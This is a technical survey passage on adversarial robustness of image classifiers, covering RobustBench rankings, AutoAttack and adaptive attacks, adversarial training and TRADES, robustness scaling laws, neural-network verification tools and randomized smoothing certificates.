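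MeanSparse shows that a defense can mislead AutoAttack without setting off the warning. It takes a network that has already undergone adversarial training and removes small variations of its internal features around their averages. These variations matter little for ordinary images but carry much of an adversarial perturbation. However, an operation that erases small variations also erases their gradients, so Auto-PGD has less to follow. Testers restored the gradients with BPDA and then ran Auto-PGD again. The results for two CIFAR-10 networks and one from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table are:

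| Original network | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, after BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to add between 1.0 and 2.1 points. Under the adaptive attack, all three networks were slightly less robust than the originals. The smallest of these losses may not mean much, but the gains disappeared. Judged by AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse would hold the record on both datasets.

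### The CIFAR-10 record

The earliest network in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ table was trained with PGD adversarial training and published by Madry and colleagues in 2018. For each year, the table below gives the best known robust accuracy of the leading network published by the end of that year.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
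| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2022 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

The record rose by almost 22 points in the first two years and by less than 8 in the next four. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues used a very large network and 300 million synthetic training images to set the record that still stood in April 2026.

If networks were ranked by their developers' own figures, a 2019 network with a reported robust accuracy of 68.7% would have held the record until 2023. AutoAttack measured its robust accuracy at 36.45%, lower than that of Madry and colleagues' network. Without a common test, the real progress made over those four years would have been almost impossible to see.

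On ImageNet, the strongest of the 21 networks in the Reznik paper is a Swin-L with 62.3%, followed by another Swin-L with 61.4% and a ConvNeXt-L with 60.5%. Reznik and colleagues left out several networks related to the ones they used to make their pictures, so this is not RobustBench's full ranking. The top two differ by only nine images in a sample of 1,000, so their order could easily change with other images.

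### Choosing attacks to fit a query limit

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis and colleagues criticize AutoAttack for testing only one perturbation budget at a time. They add that testers cannot tell how close it comes to the best possible attack, or adjust it to the number of queries they can make. Their alternative combines minimum-norm attacks, which produce a whole robustness curve, and covers the ℓ0 and ℓ1 norms as well as ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

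They collected 30 robust networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and ran seven minimum-norm attacks on 1,000 images for each network and norm. Most attacks also ran from five random starting points, and all of them ran against nine wrong classes in turn. No run could exceed 1,000 queries per image. Scionis and colleagues then chose a combination of attacks for each norm, using 17 of the networks and AttackBench's optimality score, which compares an attack's curve with the best curve that all the attacks together produce. The selection works like this:

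1. Start with no attacks.
2. Consider every possible addition, which may be a new attack or more queries for one already chosen. Divide the improvement in average optimality by the number of extra queries.
3. Make the addition with the highest ratio.
4. Repeat until the queries run out or no addition helps.

For example, suppose 200 more queries for one attack would improve optimality by 0.4 points, and 100 queries for a new attack would improve it by 0.3. That works out to 0.002 and 0.003 points per query, so the new attack is added first. This procedure is quick but may not find the best combination.

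Scionis and colleagues saved the combinations at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Each larger combination extends the smaller ones, so a tester can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same run if necessary. More queries never raise a robustness curve, so if a new network's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established network's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new network without running more.

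They compared the combinations against AutoAttack on the 13 networks not used in the selection. The table shows the results at 12,000 queries. It has no row for ℓ0 because AutoAttack does not cover it.

| Norm | Average optimality, AutoAttack | Average optimality, new combination | As good or better over the whole curve | As good or better at the standard budget | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
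|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The improvement is clearest under ℓ2. For one ImageNet network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new combination. Under ℓ∞, the norm most papers use, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger at the standard budget.

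On these 13 networks, AutoAttack used at most about 7,000 queries per image, so one run always takes fewer queries than the new combination's 12,000. But AutoAttack needs a separate run for every point on the curve, which makes the total computation hard to compare. With only 4,000 queries, the new combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 networks at the standard ℓ2 budget.

Several features of the comparison favour the new method. Scionis and colleagues measured optimality against the best results of their own attacks, which do not include FAB or Square Attack. They ran AutoAttack at only ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines. Where the real curve dips below a line, the line makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. This error could matter under ℓ∞, where the average difference in optimality is only about 0.3 points. Nine of the 13 test networks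 also came from the same paper or software package as one of the 17 used for selection, so the results may be worse on a new kind of defence.

The combinations also contain only white-box gradient attacks, so they cannot reliably test a network with masked gradients, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who replaced AutoAttack with one of these combinations would lose Square Attack, which does not use gradients.

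### Ranking networks by the whole curve

The ranking of the networks depends on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 networks at ten ℓ2 budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places. All ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places under ℓ∞. Some movement is unavoidable, because every network's accuracy starts at its clean accuracy and falls to zero as the budget grows.

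To produce a ranking without choosing a budget, they propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI):

DOI = area under the network's robustness curve / area under the best combined curve

The combined curve describes an imaginary network that is as robust on each image as the most robust real network in the pool. Suppose the smallest perturbations that cause misclassification on three images are 2, 6 and 10 for network A, and 4, 4 and 6 for network B. The imaginary network's values are then 4, 6 and 10. The area under a curve equals the average perturbation size, so relative to the combined curve, A scores 18 / 20 = 90% and B scores 14 / 20 = 70%.

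These percentages depend on which networks are in the pool. Adding network C, with distances of 4, 6 and 20, raises the sum of the best values to 30. A's score then falls to 60% and B's to 47%. Their order stays the same because the index divides every network's area by the same number. Within one norm, the DOI ranking is therefore a ranking by average distance.

That average can rank networks differently from the usual score, even at the top of the table. A CIFAR-10 network from Gowal and colleagues has the highest ℓ∞ index, 87.7%, ahead of one from Cui and colleagues with 83.8%. Under AutoAttack at the standard budget of 8/255, Gowal and colleagues' network has the lower robust accuracy, 66.5% against 67.8%, but it resists larger perturbations better.

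Whether this makes it the better network depends on which perturbations matter. A few unusually resistant images can raise the average because it gives weight to very large distances. Some adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks still classify a few images correctly at budgets near 64/255, or 0.25, but most CIFAR-10 images are already unrecognizable to people at 0.2. An index that covers the whole curve therefore rises with robustness even at budgets where the original label may no longer be right.

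Rankings also differ between norms. Gowal and colleagues' network ranks first of 20 under ℓ∞ but 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. A network trained against ℓ1 attacks ranks first under ℓ1, third under ℓ0 and ℓ2, and 16th under ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, a different network leads under each of the four norms.

### The case for keeping one simple score

A single score at a fixed budget hides all of this, and it can also hide weaknesses that have nothing to do with norms. In an example included with the RobustBench software by Croce and colleagues, an undefended network correctly labelled 74.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly labelled 22.0% to 38.8%. Adversarial training helps on average over all the corruptions. Still, Croce and colleagues warn that a high place in their rankings does not guarantee safety in real use.

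The main argument for a simple score is that it gives developers few choices. If they could pick their own norm, range of budgets and summary of the curve for each paper, most could find a combination that favoured their method. Readers would again face the problem they had in 2019, when a reported robust accuracy of 68.7% could really be 36.45%. A fixed budget is arbitrary, but it has been the same for every network since 2018, so the yearly records can be compared. An earlier project, RobustML, collected developers' claims and relied on volunteers to test them with adaptive attacks. Too few volunteers did so, and the site stopped giving a full picture of the field.

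Robust accuracy is also easier to interpret than DOI. A robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 means that the attacks failed on 73.71% of the test images, whereas a DOI of 87.7% has no meaning without the list of other networks. Someone choosing a network for a particular use can still consult the curve, and should if attackers may exceed the standard budget.

The score can remain a single number even if the attacks used to compute it change. Croce and colleagues have promised to replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently outperforms it with a similar amount of compute. The attack combinations in *Adversarial Frontiers* would come close to meeting that condition under ℓ2 if a black-box attack were added, but they do not yet come close under ℓ∞.

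## Adversarial training and what it costs in accuracy

The top-ranked networks on RobustBench are robust mainly because of adversarial training. This method takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, and the resulting networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinarily trained ones do.

### How a training step works

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images low. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even when an attacker picks the worst perturbation for each image:

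minimize over θ the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner problem is a fixed-budget attack, and the outer problem is ordinary training on the results. For CIFAR-10, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* describes a training step like this:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within 8/255 of the original.
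2. Run seven PGD steps of 2/255 against the network as it stands, to raise the loss.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights so that the loss falls.

The next step needs new perturbations because the network has changed. Step 4 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the function is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the experiments.

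Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measure the extra computation of adversarial training in forward passes. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. An attack step takes about two, because its backward pass computes a gradient only for the image. Seven attack steps and the weight update therefore take 7 × 2 + 3 = 17, nearly six times as much as an ordinary step. The usual recipe now has ten attack steps and a more complicated loss, which brings the total to 27 forward passes, or nine times as much as an ordinary step.

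Training with attacks that need less computation did not work well in the 2017 experiments. Networks trained on FGSM examples at the full perturbation budget learned to classify those examples but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks sometimes assigned every image to the same class. A network with layers ten times wider did better, with 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The same design reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training.

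### TRADES and its weighting term

An attacked network can be wrong for two reasons. Suppose it misclassifies 12 of 100 test images without any attack, and an attacker can change its answer on another 30. Its robust error is 42%, made up of a clean error of 12% and a "boundary error" of 30%. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed TRADES to reduce the two separately. Its loss is

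L(f(x), y) + β · max L(f(x), f(x + δ)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalizes any difference between the model's outputs for an image and its perturbed version, whether or not the answer is correct. The attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the image itself the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

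The weight β sets the balance between the terms. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it with 20-step PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4. Raising it further to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 more points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by just a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

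With a larger network and β set to 6, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 47.0% for the 2017 method. Li and colleagues found that TRADES can accidentally mask gradients, so its PGD scores need checking with other attacks.

### Larger networks and synthetic images

The record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has since risen from 44% to nearly 74%. Researchers have used larger networks, but changing their design alone has added little. One redesign of the WideResNet, the usual type of network for this task, raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.07%.

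Extra training images have helped much more, as the theory of Schmidt and colleagues predicts. The second term in TRADES doesn't use the label, so even unlabelled images are useful. Since 2021, most of the extra images have come from diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2025, measured the effect. They trained the same vision transformer with different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 pictures and 50 million synthetic ones:

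| Synthetic share | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Synthetic images raised both clean and robust accuracy by about 17 percentage points. The best value of β in TRADES depended on the type of network. WideResNets trained with synthetic images had been most robust with β at 5, but this transformer did better with β at 3. Raising β from 3 to 6 lowered its clean accuracy from 94.35% to 93.07% and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.31% to 70.69%.

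With a larger transformer and five times as much training, Wu and colleagues reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. That would have put the network first in RobustBench's April 2026 table.

### Scaling laws and the predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this approach could go. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss under attack. For synthetic pictures as good as real ones, it is

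loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink very slowly. Halving the first takes a network 18 times larger, and halving the second takes 20 times as many pictures. Computation grows with N × D, so halving both takes more than 350 times as much.

The last term, 0.48, remains however large the network and the dataset become. Bartoldson and colleagues found that accuracy under attack was close to 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss, which puts the ceiling on that accuracy at 89.8%. A second formula, fitted to the same kind of data, has a final term of 0.52, which gives a ceiling of about 87%. With pictures from one of the best generators they used, the ceiling would be about 84%. These are long extrapolations from networks that scored below 75%, so the exact figures are uncertain.

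According to the formula, the previous record holder had too many weights for the number of pictures it was trained on. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained on more pictures with the same computation, had about 1 point higher robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues reached their record robust accuracy of 73.71% with a network of 366 million weights, trained on the real pictures and 300 million different synthetic ones, many of which were used more than once.

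Training the model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰, an estimated 3,000 years of work for 25,000 top-end processors. Any large improvement will therefore have to come from better methods.

### Attacked pictures that no longer show their class

A ceiling below 100% could mean that some attacked pictures no longer match their labels. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the altered versions, and the three people then classified the originals.

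On average, the people correctly labelled about 64% of the altered pictures, and GPT-4 correctly labelled 44%. If the people got all the other 7,371 altered test pictures right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling from the first formula.

The researchers judged 727 of the altered pictures "invalid" because at most one of the four participants named the right class and none did so with high confidence. In 39% of these, most participants made the same mistake as the network. An attack on a robust network has to change features that people also use, so it can turn a blurry deer into something that looks like a horse. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

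The close match between the two estimates is partly luck. The participants also got more than a tenth of the original pictures wrong, which are only 32 pixels wide, and this accounts for about 3 of the 9.5 points they lost. Three participants from the research team are also too few for a precise figure. But they did much worse on the altered pictures than on the originals, so a budget of 8/255 does sometimes change what a CIFAR-10 picture appears to show, and a perfect score at that budget is neither achievable nor desirable.

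### The gap in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks seldom report how accurate the same network would be with ordinary training. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, makes this comparison for 186 networks from RobustBench. The table shows how many points lower their clean accuracy is, on average, than with ordinary training.

| Benchmark | Robust networks | Gap to the same or a similar design | Gap to the same design only | Gap to the best ordinary network |
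|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 networks) | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 networks) | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 networks) | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 networks) | 17.9 |

About half the matches are approximate, because nobody has published an accuracy for that exact design with ordinary training. At least one match looks wrong. The most robust CIFAR-100 network, a WideResNet-70-16, has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which *VanillaBench* lists as 20.21 points below its match. That implies an accuracy of 95.34% for the match, which is exactly the figure *VanillaBench* uses for this design on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75%. The average gap of 17.5 points is therefore probably too high. The 14.0-point average from exact matches is safer, although it covers only ten networks.

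The averages also combine old and new networks, and the newer ones lose less accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' network reaches 93.68% clean accuracy, only 1.7 points below the 95.34% that *VanillaBench* uses for the similar WideResNet-70-16. Wu and colleagues' transformer is slightly above 95.34%. But the best ordinary CIFAR-10 network reaches 99.5%, so someone who needs the highest possible clean accuracy would still lose about 4 points by choosing a robust network.

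The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks has also risen, from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The most robust one in *VanillaBench*, a Swin-L transformer, has a clean accuracy of 78.8%, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary network. This 12.2-point gap is large for a budget of 4/255, half the one used for CIFAR-10. The average gap of 8.5 points may even be too low, because many of the ordinary networks were trained with older recipes that engineers have since improved.

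### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the loss in accuracy may be unavoidable. They constructed a problem with two classes, +1 and −1. The first value of each example equals the correct class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other values are mostly noise, shifted slightly towards the correct class.

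Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak values, each with a shift of 0.03 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct class 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every value by 0.06 can reverse all the shifts, and the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. This attacker can't reverse the first value, because that would take a change of 2. A classifier that uses only the first value is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

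No classifier can do much better on both measures. After the attack, an example of class +1 whose first value is also +1 has weak values like those of class −1, so it is indistinguishable from an unaltered example of class −1 whose first value is wrong. Unaltered examples with a wrong first value make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It must classify the rest correctly, in this case as −1, and it will wrongly give the same answer for the attacked examples of class +1. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 1/5 = 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. More training data would not help, because the limit applies to any classifier on this data distribution.

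One objection is that the attack changes the true class. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) considers an example of class +1 whose first value wrongly points to class −1. After the attacker reverses the weak values, everything about the example points to −1, so classifying it as −1 is hardly a mistake. The same objection applies to a simpler construction from Zhang and colleagues, in which the two classes alternate along a line in intervals as narrow as the attack budget.

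Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether the classes in real datasets lie that close together. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training pictures from different classes are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, or about 54/255. If an attacker moves one of these pictures by 8/255, it is still within 8/255 of its own class and at least 46/255 from any other, so a classifier that chooses the nearest class would still label it correctly. Yang and colleagues proved that such a classifier is perfectly accurate and robust whenever the classes are far enough apart. They found similar separation in MNIST, a set of house numbers and part of ImageNet, except for a few duplicate or very noisy pictures.

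The proof assumes that the classifier has access to every picture in each class. A real network must classify new pictures, which may be far from all its training examples, so the proof does not show how to train one. Yang and colleagues blamed current training methods for the remaining gap. Robust networks did much better on their training pictures than on test pictures. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, improved both clean and robust accuracy.

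*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version of TRADES that trains the robust network to reproduce an ordinary network's predictions on unlabelled images, both before and after an attack. This should help the robust network keep the ordinary network's accuracy.

In the experiments with synthetic pictures, more data raised clean and robust accuracy together, which supports Yang and colleagues. Much of the early gap evidently came from a lack of data. However, a perturbation may still change a picture's class even when photographs of different classes are well separated. The deer that comes to look like a horse, for example, may be far, in ℓ∞, from every photograph of a horse.

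Tsipras and colleagues also made the weaker claim, which is harder to dismiss, that today's networks get some of their accuracy from non-robust features even if a perfect robust classifier exists. Adversarial training stops networks from using those features, so they lose accuracy until they learn better ones.

### Purification and mixed models

Some defenses try to avoid the drawbacks of adversarial training. Diffusion purification adds noise to an incoming image, removes it with a diffusion model and classifies the result. The classifier needs no adversarial training, but every image takes much longer to process. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) lists robust accuracies of 71.29% and 70.47% for two such methods on CIFAR-10. Both were measured with the version of AutoAttack for random networks, which omits FAB and Square Attack. Better attacks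 have lowered purification scores before, so these figures are weaker evidence of robustness than a similar score for an ordinary adversarially trained network.

A developer can also combine a robust network with a more accurate one by taking a weighted average of their output probabilities. Suppose an attack on an image of a cat makes the accurate network assign "dog" a probability of 1, while the robust network still assigns "cat" 0.6. With equal weights, the combined probability of "cat" is only 0.3, and the image is misclassified. If the accurate network's weight is reduced to 0.1, the probability rises to 0.54, and the image is classified correctly. The mixture works only if the robust network stays fairly confident under attack.

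MixedNUTS, a 2024 method of this kind, has the highest clean accuracy of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ comparison, at 95.23%. It has an AutoAttack score on RobustBench, so it has had a more complete standard test than the purification methods. But an attack designed for the mixture would be a better test, because it could target both networks at once.

### A network of oscillators

In September 2026, Habibi and colleagues reported a network that used neither adversarial training nor purification. Its internal units are oscillators, each represented by an arrow that can rotate in a plane. At every step, each arrow turns partly towards its neighbours, which may stop a small disturbance from spreading. The network first learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another, and is then trained with labels in the ordinary way.

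On CIFAR-10, the model had a clean accuracy of 86.81% and a robust accuracy of 76.63% under the random version of AutoAttack. Training it took about 1/358 as much computation as training Bartoldson and colleagues' network. The result would be remarkable if the robust accuracy were confirmed.

There are good reasons to doubt that the new network is as robust as reported. When Habibi and colleagues tested it on adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50, its accuracy fell to 70.59%. This attack, which had no access to the network, thus did better than one with full access, a common sign of gradient masking. Examples from an ordinary network usually have little effect on a robust one, and they lowered the accuracy of the 2017 adversarially trained network only from 87.3% to about 86%.

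The results are also very sensitive to the settings. Letting the arrows rotate in four dimensions instead of two raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but reduced robust accuracy to 0.03%. Even two runs listed with identical settings had robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%.

Habibi and colleagues point out that Square Attack was less effective than the white-box attacks, as expected if the gradients are sound. They also acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks might lower the score. Their transfer test already shows robust accuracy is no higher than 70.59%. They have not tested the network on ImageNet.

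## Certificates that no small perturbation can succeed

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, while mathematical proofs give a lower bound. This lower bound is called certified accuracy, and it is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer.

For some networks, the provable robust accuracy is close to the accuracy measured under attack. RobustBench lists a five-layer network from 2020 with a robust accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack and a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%, both at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The difference is 40 of the 10,000 test images, which AutoAttack fails to break but which are not proven robust. But the network's clean accuracy is 44.73%, less than half that of the best defended networks.

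### Bound propagation on two neurons

Proofs of this kind work with ranges of values. Suppose an attacker can change two pixels by a and b, each between −1 and 1, and the network has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a − b)

margin = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂

The unaltered image is at (0, 0), where the margin is 2.5. The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes the lowest and highest possible value at each stage. Both a + b and a − b lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 2. The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. Because this bound is negative, it does not rule out a successful perturbation.

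The bound is too pessimistic because the two neurons can't both reach 2. The first needs b = 1 and the second needs b = −1, but IBP doesn't keep track of this connection. Linear bound propagation does, by replacing each neuron with straight lines that lie above and below it. For any z between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is at most z/2 + 1, so

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (a + b)/2 + 1 + (a − b)/2 + 1 = a + 2 ≤ 3

The b terms cancel, and the lower bound on the margin rises to −0.5. That is better but still not a proof.

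Branch-and-bound completes the proof by splitting the problem into cases, according to whether a neuron's input is positive or negative. Within each case, the neuron is exactly linear.

| Case | Margin | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| a + b ≤ 0 | 2.5 − h₂ | 0.5 |
| a + b > 0 and a − b ≤ 0 | 2.5 − a − b | 0.5 |
| a + b > 0 and a − b > 0 | 2.5 − 2a | 0.5 |

The margin is at least 0.5 in every case, so no allowed change can fool this network.

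The number of cases can double with every neuron that needs splitting, so thirty such neurons could produce about a billion cases. Verifiers avoid most of them by not splitting neurons whose input can't change sign and by dropping a case as soon as its bound is positive. Even so, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) notes that hard cases often still can't be solved with a reasonable amount of computation.

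### Verification tools and the 2026 competition

The open-source library auto_LiRPA computes linear bounds for many kinds of network, and the verifier α,β-CROWN builds on it. The α part improves the bounds with gradient steps, and the β part incorporates into them the conditions that define each case. MATLAB users have had an interface to α,β-CROWN since release R2026a, as MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* explains. Marabou, another well-known verifier, treats a network as a set of constraints to solve.

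Researchers compare such tools every year at VNN-COMP. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools. Marabou was not among them, although its team contributed a set of problems. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets, on subjects including image classifiers, aircraft collision avoidance and power grids. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organizers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each set scored 100.

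| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

α,β-CROWN solved about 94% of the problems. Vibecheck, a newcomer, came close behind. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

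SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that runs PGD and then auto_LiRPA's linear bounds without splitting into cases, proved only 544 properties. This gives an idea of how much branch-and-bound adds, but somewhat overstates it, because SuperSimple was entered in fewer problem sets and the designers of several sets had removed problems that simple bounds could solve.

Most of the image classifiers in the competition were small, so the 94% doesn't mean that a verifier can certify 94% of images for any network. The CIFAR-100 networks had 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, while the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 366 million. One problem set used an ImageNet network with 138 million weights, but the set had only 18 problems, and some of those let the attacker change only one pixel.

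### Training a network to be provable

A developer can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove. This certified training uses a loss calculated from the bounds, and that loss is never lower than the true worst-case loss. Adversarial training instead relies on an attack to find the worst perturbation. Kaulen and colleagues point out that the best current certified training methods use IBP, even though its bounds are loose.

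This usually lowers clean accuracy a lot. To reduce the IBP loss, the network has to keep its ranges narrow at every layer, which probably also stops it from responding to useful details. Newer methods therefore combine the IBP loss with the loss from an ordinary attack. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10. α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of the 10,000 test images.

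| ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 2/255, the wide network may not be less robust than the standard one. If every undecided image turned out to be safe, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. The reported certified accuracy therefore depends partly on the verifier's time limit.

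At 8/255, certified accuracy is only about 3 points higher than for the 2020 network on RobustBench, though clean accuracy is more than 12 points higher. This fits Kaulen and colleagues' finding that recent progress in certified training is smaller than the original papers suggested, especially at larger budgets. They tuned each method for many balances between clean and certified accuracy, and found that older methods had often looked worse because their developers had tuned them poorly.

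### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify much larger networks because it never looks inside them. The method goes as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each. The noise in every colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify all the copies and take a vote. The class with the most votes is the answer.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound on the winner's true vote share, the share it would get from infinitely many copies.
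4. Convert that bound into an ℓ2 radius within which the winner cannot change.

The formula for the last step comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, give it as

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A and p_B are the true vote shares of the top two classes and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose σ is 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the shares are 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

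R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64

The worst case shows why this works. Suppose the network labels an image "cat" unless the noise pushes it more than 0.64 in one direction. That is 1.28 standard deviations, so it happens 10% of the time. An attacker who moves the image by 0.3 in that direction leaves a margin of 0.34, and the vote for cat falls to about 75%. A move of 0.64 leaves no margin and ties the vote. No network with the same 90% share can lose votes faster.

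In practice nobody knows the true shares, so the certified radius is computed from a lower bound estimated from sampled copies. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies vote for cat, the lower bound on cat's true share is about 0.89 at 99.9% confidence, which reduces the certified radius from 0.64 to about 0.61. Even if all 10,000 copies vote for cat, the lower bound is only about 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ. Using 100,000 copies raises that limit to only 3.8σ.

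Larger radii therefore need more noise, but more noise makes the images harder to classify. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) shows this effect for one CIFAR-10 classifier. The table gives certified accuracy at four ℓ2 radii.

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 28.58% | 0% |
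| 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 19.34% | 4.89% |

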